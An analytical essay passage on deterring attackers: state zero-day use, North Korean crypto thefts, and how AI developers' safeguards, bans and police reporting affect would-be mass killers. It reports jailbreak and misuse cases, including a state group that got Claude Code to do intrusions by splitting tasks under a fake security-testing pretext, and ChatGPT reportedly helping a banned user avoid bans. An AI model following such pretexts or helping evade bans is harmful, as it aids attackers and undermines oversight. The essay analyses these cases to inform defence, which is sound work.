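|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| By Chinese state-linked groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| By financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

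Cost seems to have more influence on what attackers choose to break. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a historic low, after their makers had spent years strengthening them. Just over half of the zero-days that Google linked to state espionage groups were in security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between a company's network and the internet. Flaws in these products are often simpler to exploit, and most edge devices can't run the software that detects intruders. Attackers seem to have moved from an expensive target to a cheaper one. But Google thinks attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may have gone unseen.

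Some of the 2025 total also reflects better defences, which can make attacks harder by forcing attackers to combine multiple flaws. Several phone exploits combined three or more, so a single break-in could add at least three to the count.

Governments that can't develop exploits can pay vendors for access to them. For the first time, Google linked more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, than to states' own espionage groups. If a vendor pays $7 million for an exploit and spreads the cost over twenty customers, each pays $350,000. An expensive exploit can also pass to other users. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* mentions Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that turned up in a commercial surveillance operation, in state-linked espionage and among criminals.

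A state can also steal what it needs to find new flaws. In a 2025 campaign, hackers linked to China took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the hackers could use it to look for flaws in those companies' products. If so, one break-in could lower the cost, *C*, of many later ones.

### North Korea steals for revenue

North Korea hacks for money, and US officials say it spends the proceeds on its weapons programmes. On 21 February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency Ethereum from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. According to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, the hackers exploited free storage software that Bybit used when moving its Ethereum, most likely after gaining access through phishing. They laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours.

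Fortune (2025) puts the loss at $1.4 billion, roughly 40% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year. Thieves took more than $3.4 billion in total, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. North Korea stole over $2 billion of that, a record for the country.

North Korea passed that record in a single afternoon on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that the country stole $7.4 billion in 2026 up to the end of October and $12.8 billion since 2017.

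One theft can dominate a year's total, so the totals are a poor guide to the trend. Excluding the Binance theft, North Korea stole about $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026, compared with a little over $600 million in all of 2025 excluding the Bybit theft. The total from smaller thefts therefore seems to have grown too. TRM Labs put North Korea's thefts in the first half of 2026 at $643 million, about two-thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in those months, according to RYT9's Thai news page *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*.

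### Whether better security or frozen funds changed its conduct

Exchanges have had strong reasons to improve their security since the Bybit theft, but North Korea has kept targeting them. It may have changed its methods. Google linked five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, when the groups' income reached what was then a record. They had cheaper ways to break in. Fortune reports that some of the country's undercover IT workers used their access at cryptocurrency companies to cause large breaches. Other hackers tricked people into clicking on malicious links.

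The Binance attack may also have started with an employee. Binance initially found that the hackers may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals (Martin 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). It later found other points of entry. It had found no sign that anyone had stolen its wallet keys, so protecting the keys wouldn't have been enough.

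Chainalysis sees a shift towards fewer and larger thefts. This could be because small exchanges have improved their security, or because large exchanges hold more money. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, according to Chainalysis figures in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). If this average covers only North Korean attacks, a total of $7.4 billion implies about 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the average would be about $27 million, so the apparent shift in 2026 could come entirely from that one theft.

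Freezing stolen money has had a clearer effect on what North Korea earns. Soon after the Binance theft, companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) and the managers of one blockchain froze nearly $2.7 billion, or 42% of the haul. But the remaining $3.7 billion is more than all thieves took from the cryptocurrency industry in 2025. The hackers have been converting their money mainly into Ethereum, which has no issuer to freeze it.

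The hackers also launder money faster than investigators can trace it. The tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, and the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its money to Chinese criminals in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the money will be frozen.

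Launderers will presumably pay less for stolen money if they expect more of it to be frozen. Suppose they would pay 60 cents per stolen dollar if nobody could freeze anything, and 35 cents if they expected to lose 42%. North Korea's income from a theft the size of Bybit's would fall from $840 million to about $490 million. If the attack cost $10 million, investigators would have to freeze nearly 99% of the money to make it unprofitable. For a $27 million theft with the same attack cost, freezing about 40% would be enough.

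North Korea's best alternative, *A*, is also poor, because international sanctions block most of its legal trade. Its IT workers' salaries bring in far less than $6 billion. So freezes reduce what it earns without giving it a reason to stop. Victims have recovered little so far. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that a US court has let the government seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that the $28 million Binance got back in early December was the first major recovery.

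### The 2015 agreement between the US and China

China is a better test than North Korea of whether political costs deter attackers, because it has far more to lose. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying on each other's governments and armed forces.

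The US had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014, it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before Xi's visit, officials signaled that they were preparing economic sanctions. The agreement spared China those sanctions and an embarrassing state visit.

In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for China. Their successful break-ins had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. On its face, this is one of the largest recorded changes in behaviour after a threat against a state.

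But the agreement can't have caused most of the decline, because FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, over a year earlier. That timing fits the charges against the five officers better. It also fits changes inside China, where Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing hacking under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. An officer who had been stealing secrets for a local company in his spare time might have stopped because he feared Xi's investigators, even without US pressure.

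FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected. If China shifted work from careless military units to skilled civilian intelligence officers, detected break-ins would fall even if American companies were losing just as much information. The agreement covered only commercial theft, so a count of all break-ins is a poor test of it. If it worked, commercial theft should have fallen more than spying on governments, but the two can be hard to tell apart because hackers who copy an aircraft maker's designs may be serving the air force, a state-owned manufacturer or both.

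The improvement did not last. In late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency accused China of breaking the agreement. That December, the US charged two Chinese men with helping their country's intelligence service to hack technology suppliers and, through them, companies in at least a dozen countries. By then the two governments were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping its promise. Political pressure probably helped reduce the more visible hacking for a few years, but it worked only while the US had something to offer or withhold.

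### Indictments and sanctions

Most state hackers whom the US has charged have never appeared in court. The main effect of the charges is that these hackers can't safely travel to countries that might extradite them. In 2018, for example, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and sent him to the US, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal aviation secrets. But a government can avoid this risk by telling its officers to stay at home.

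North Korea's record is strong evidence that charges and sanctions don't deter it. The US charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over the WannaCry attack and other hacks, and sanctioned the country's main hacking groups in 2019. North Korea's thefts then grew much larger. In 2022 the US sanctioned two services that mix cryptocurrency to hide its origin, and the hackers moved much of their business to a third. Thefts might have grown faster without these measures, since the cryptocurrency market was also growing, but North Korea plainly still found hacking worthwhile.

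For booter customers, raising the chance of getting caught mattered more than raising the penalty. But even certain blame does not deter an attacker who expects no further punishment, such as North Korea. The FBI publicly named North Korea two days after the Binance theft, and North Korea must have expected this, so *q* was close to one. *S* was low because the country was already under heavy sanctions and had little left for anyone to take away.

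### States that use AI models for hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it was highly confident worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

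The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account. Nobody outside the group can say whether it would have done better or worse by hand.

Reports from 2026, such as Google's on the North Korean group APT45, suggest that states kept using these tools. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that after the Binance theft, researchers judging from the outside told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques pointed to wider use of AI, possibly to help select targets. Elliptic's co-founder thought the automated laundering was probably done by ordinary software under human supervision.

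Anthropic spent ten days investigating the Chinese group, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. The bans would have cost the group very little. Suppose it needs 50 accounts, a developer closes all of them every week, and each replacement costs $500 for a phone number, a payment card and a borrowed identity. That comes to $1.3 million a year, which is more than most hobbyists could afford but less than Zerodium's price for one iPhone exploit in 2016.

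A ban may disrupt an operation worth more than the accounts. The victims learn of the attack and can remove the intruders, which reduces *p*. The developer also has a record of what the hackers typed, including their targets and methods, and can build filters to recognise them next time. A spy agency may dislike that exposure more than the expense. It can avoid exposure by running a downloaded model on its own computers, where no developer can watch or ban it. It then gives up whatever extra ability the best commercial model offers, but this loss shrinks each time somebody releases a better model for download.

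### Why states hold back from biological weapons

States have far more money, better laboratories and more trained scientists than Aum had, yet since the Second World War they have hardly ever used biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Nearly every country has joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to create it and then secretly expanded a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, though both countries deny it. The treaty makes it harder for countries to admit to having these weapons and probably discourages many that had little use for them.

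Retaliation is a stronger restraint on use because a state, unlike a terrorist group, cannot hide. An enemy can strike its capital, army and economy. A state that tried to pass off an attack as a natural outbreak could face nuclear retaliation if it were found out. States with nuclear weapons also have less need for biological ones, which was one reason President Richard Nixon felt able to end the American offensive programme in 1969.

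Biological weapons also endanger the country that makes them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, but a contagious disease could spread back across the border and kill far more of the attacker's own citizens. That danger would matter less to a cult that wants the world to end.

A chatbot's refusals add almost nothing to these restraints. A government with its own specialists can ask them instead, and if it wants a model's help, it can train one or remove the safeguards from a downloaded one. Refusals could slow a poor country with few trained biologists, or a small team that a government wanted to keep secret from its own scientists. Even then, the state could send students abroad or hire foreign experts, and it has years to do so.

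## Deterring people who would use AI to kill on a large scale

Someone with no laboratory training who wants to kill thousands of people might badly need a chatbot's help, unlike a government with its own biologists. AI developers have designed some of their strongest safeguards to stop such people.

### A huge payoff and a tiny chance

An attacker who wants to kill on a large scale isn't after money, so cutting off his income won't deter him. He needs only one success, and if he expects to die, he may not care about prison. He resembles the ideologue in the opening example, who carried on after the defender quadrupled the cost of an attack.

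But that ideologue still had a one-in-five chance of success. A novice who tries to make a biological weapon has a far smaller chance, which makes him more sensitive to added burdens. Suppose he values a successful attack at 10,000 units and thinks a model's help would give him a 1% chance, for an expected gain of 100. He counts the work as a loss of 40, which leaves 60. His best alternative, a shooting, is worth 16, so he goes ahead with the biological weapon. If safeguards cut his chance to 0.2%, his expected gain falls to 20, less than the loss from the work. If they instead leave his chance at 1% but raise that loss to 90, he is left with 10 and prefers the shooting.

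This works only if the attacker judges his chances realistically. If he believes his chance of success is 2% when it is really 0.2%, he thinks his margin is 160 and carries on, much as Aum Shinrikyo did through years of failure. An attacker who switches to a shooting still kills people, though probably far fewer.

A developer can't easily tell whether its safeguards have deterred an attacker or only stopped him this time. A user who stops asking after a few refusals may have abandoned his plan, but he may also have moved to another company's model or bought a gun. The difference matters because an attacker who was only stopped can try again next year, when models will be better.

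### Whom developers plan for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses mainly on individuals or groups who have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls such people novices. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and doesn't specify their education.

| Developer | Harm in question | What safeguards must achieve |
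|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | catastrophe from a known chemical or biological weapon | a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause it |
| OpenAI | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | a sufficient reduction in the risk before release |
| Google | additional expected harm "at severe scale" | a reduction of the added risk to an acceptable level |

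None of these standards requires a developer to stop every attempt. Anthropic wants safeguards that are hard to get past reliably and for long, which allows for an occasional jailbreak. It sets a higher standard for models that could help design new weapons, where it also plans for teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic expects to meet its standards but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

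The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it may also consider whether other public models offer similar help with weaker safeguards. Considering other models makes sense for a single company, since blocking a request achieves little if a rival's model will answer it. But if every company does this, each release can seem to add little risk even though the models together make an attack much easier.

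The companies have reached different conclusions about their own models. Anthropic activated stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as having a high capability in biology, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind vice president said in July that Google's models had not reached the critical level. Those models may be just as capable as the others, since each company sets its own threshold. OpenAI's threshold may soon change, because it was preparing a new version of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

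### How much a model helps a novice

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. In a trial that Anthropic summarised in its February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The result had a margin of error of 13 points, so the trial couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Still, every participant's plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

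*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, although developers may deliberately let models answer many such questions because students and researchers ask them too.

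Laboratory work is a better test of whether people can use what they learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to eight weeks on five harmless tasks. About half had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. About four people in this group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without AI.

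There were so few successes that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The measured benefit was therefore smallest in the experiment closest to real work. Aum's experience also suggests that practical skill is a serious obstacle. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of its February report, because it had already decided to give that model the stronger safeguards. As a result, the published trials provide little evidence about how much the newest models would help.

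### Turning hours into risk

Once a model might give real help, its developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes between arguing that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous and arguing that safeguards control the danger.

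Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it, and they calculate the yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

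*a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the average damage from a success. *p*(*t*) is an attacker's chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work. For each length of time, the formula multiplies the share of attackers who would work that long by their chance of success, then adds up the results. The developer calculates this for a world without the model and for a world with the model and its safeguards, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

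Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Experts write a set of dangerous requests, and paid testers record how long it takes them to get useful answers. A separate team estimates how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer adds this to the testers' times. If an attacker would make *Q* requests per day with an unprotected model, then

*p*<sub>safe</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>open</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

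where *r* is the number of requests and *E*(*r*) is the time he loses to safeguards while making them. In other words, he makes the same progress as before but takes longer, so he is more likely to give up first.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 attackers, 700 would give up after a month, 200 after three months and 100 after a year. With an unprotected model, their chances of success are 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Without AI, their chances are a tenth of that. Safeguards cost each of them nine months, and anyone who can't get past them does as well as he would have done without AI. The table gives the expected number of successes:

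| Willing to spend | Attackers | No AI | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 700 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Three months | 200 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| One year | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 1.27 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 6.93 successes to 0.5, a fall of 93%. All of the remaining added risk comes from the 100 most patient people, who still have three months of useful work left after getting past the safeguards. If there were 200 of them, the added risk would double. The result therefore depends heavily on how long attackers are willing to work, which developers can't measure in an experiment and have to estimate using expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

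In the model, time is also the only way safeguards affect the result. It counts a ban as lost hours but leaves out the fear of a police visit and the possibility of an arrest that ends the attempt. In that respect, it probably underestimates what safeguards can do.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers needed time to use the AI's help. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Successful hijackings inspired others, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A one-month delay would also be too long for any attack that a person could prepare in days.

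### A hundred people with intent

A simpler example shows the difference between deterrence and prevention. Suppose 100 people want to kill on a large scale, and each would have a 1% chance of success with a model's help and none without it. If all get help and their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Safeguards | People who persist | People who get help | Chance of at least one success |
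|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 63% |
| Deter 90 people but block nobody | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Deter nobody but block four in five | 100 | 20 | 18% |
| Deter 90 people and block four in five of the rest | 10 | 2 | 2% |

Safeguards that both deter and block reduce the risk to 2%, even though neither effect is close to perfect. If a working jailbreak becomes public, one person's discovery can remove the obstacle for everyone, as happened with published software exploits. The ten who persisted can then all get help, and some of those who gave up may return. If half of those who gave up return, 55 people get help and the chance of a success rises to 42%. If they all return, the chance is 63% again.

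The longer a jailbreak works, the more it raises the risk. If the developer fixes it within a day, attackers have little time to use it on a project that takes months, though they keep any answers they already have. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on criminal markets, and it offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That is more than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' model could pay, but a seller might still earn more by selling to two such novices than by claiming the bounty.

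The 2% is also too optimistic if the people who persist are the most capable, as seems to have happened with Denuvo. Suppose the ten who persist have a 5% chance each, and the other 90 have about 0.56% each. The risk without safeguards is still about 64%. But if two of the ten get help, the risk is 10% rather than 2%, and if their skill lets five of them get help, it is 23%.

The example also assumes that nobody can succeed without AI. If each person has a 0.1% chance without it, the overall risk would be 9.5% with no model and 11% with a protected one, so safeguards would still remove nearly all of the risk that AI adds. But if AI makes success only 1.4 times as likely, the best estimate for a typical task in the laboratory trial, a 1% chance with AI implies a 0.7% chance without it. Blocking everyone's access would then reduce the overall risk only from 63% to 51%. The history of failed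 biological attacks suggests that a novice's unaided chance is far below 0.7%, but a developer still needs to know the uplift before it can say how much its safeguards achieve.

### Violent people who consulted chatbots

The known cases mostly involve guns, knives and bombs. On 1 January 2025, a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing only himself. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites Cambridge researchers' interviews with members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said they used chatbots a lot. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), plotters used AI to learn about explosives and operational security, picture their attacks and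 refine their tactics.

These cases show that some violent people ask chatbots for help, but not how much the help mattered. Chatbots are now so common that some attackers would use one even if a search engine would work just as well. The cases also leave out anyone discouraged by a chatbot's refusal.

Evidence about biological weapons is thinner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reported that in one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Such a request could come from a would-be killer, a careless scientist or someone testing the safeguards.

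### Hours of work and wrong answers

The time needed to get past safeguards varies widely with the subject. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US government investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026, and that all four helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This took less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, participants spent about 925 hours for each person who got through all the questions. Hundreds of hours of work might deter someone who has been planning a murder for weeks, but half a day won't.

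Hobbyists may enjoy spending hundreds of hours on a chatbot, but for most would-be killers that time is only a burden. Broekaret and Clarke describe a theory by the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin that violent extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use. If she is right, many of them would choose another weapon long before they had put in that much time.

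Failure deters an attacker only if he notices it. A refusal is obvious, but a novice may not recognise a serious mistake in a confident answer. The mistakes in Anthropic's planning trial would therefore have prevented attacks without deterring anyone. A chatbot's encouragement can even make a novice more willing to attack, by leading him to overestimate his chances. Developers' public warnings might also encourage attackers, since American warnings helped to interest al-Qaeda in biological weapons. Developers still have good reason to tell the public and regulators what their models can do, but they could report just as prominently how often novices fail.

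### Bans, identification and the police

A ban alone is a weak deterrent. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but had not told the police. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the shooter kept using ChatGPT, which reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban.

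The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case also checks identities, so a banned user who tries to open another account risks drawing attention. But millions of harmless users have to identify themselves too.

Identification also makes it possible to involve the police. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. The information reached the FBI, and local investigators arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He wasn't deterred from telling ChatGPT about his plan, probably because he didn't expect anyone to report him. But the police may have prevented a murder, and publicity about such cases could make others more cautious.

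A report to the police should worry even someone who doesn't fear prison, because an arrest before the attack means he fails. In the decision rule, reporting lowers *p* as well as raising *q*. If he has to make 50 suspicious requests and each has a 3% chance of leading to a police visit, he has a 78% chance of a visit before he finishes. This makes reporting the most promising deterrent for people patient enough to outlast refusals and bans.

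Reporting also affects innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a mass killing. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others will flag about 1,000 innocent people. Only about one in twelve flagged users would be dangerous, so trained staff would have to review each case before calling the police. Novelists, students and people with disturbing thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who would have taken its advice to get help.

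Monitoring has to find dangerous users before a developer can act against them. According to Anthropic's February report, the company gave less priority to checking conversations afterwards for biological and chemical misuse because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. Its main defence was to block dangerous answers as they were being written. Blocking helps prevent misuse, but if a developer does nothing else, the user is free to try again.

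### Three objections

Delays won't stop everyone, which is the most common objection to them, and the people who persist are likely to be more dangerous than those who give up. But persistence doesn't give them laboratory skill, and each person who gives up is one fewer who might succeed. A developer should judge its safeguards by how many capable people still get help, and use identification and police reports against those whom delays don't stop.

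Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. They may not need to, because many public chatbots have weak safeguards. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that eight of ten chatbots tested by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN helped researchers posing as 13-year-old boys plan violence in more than half of their responses. DW reported that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and 32% produced usable information.

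This objection is convincing wherever a freely available model is already good enough for the attacker's purpose. Safeguards on the best closed models then deter only people who don't know about the alternative or can't use it. Where the closed models are clearly better, their safeguards delay attackers until open models catch up. If that takes six months, governments and hospitals have only six more months to prepare for each new capability. Such preparation can reduce the damage from an attack even if it doesn't discourage the attacker.

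Safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists, whose questions about a dangerous virus may look just like an attacker's. Developers usually respond by giving vetted people wider access. Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers and exempted a few hundred other users, not counting a separate version for US government staff with security clearance. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises special access for trusted institutions, and Google is expanding access for trusted researchers.

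Vetting helps scientists at established institutions more than students or independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. Every exemption also creates an account worth stealing and relies on someone vetting the user properly. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. If one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale, there was about a 5% chance that at least one of the 50,000 did.
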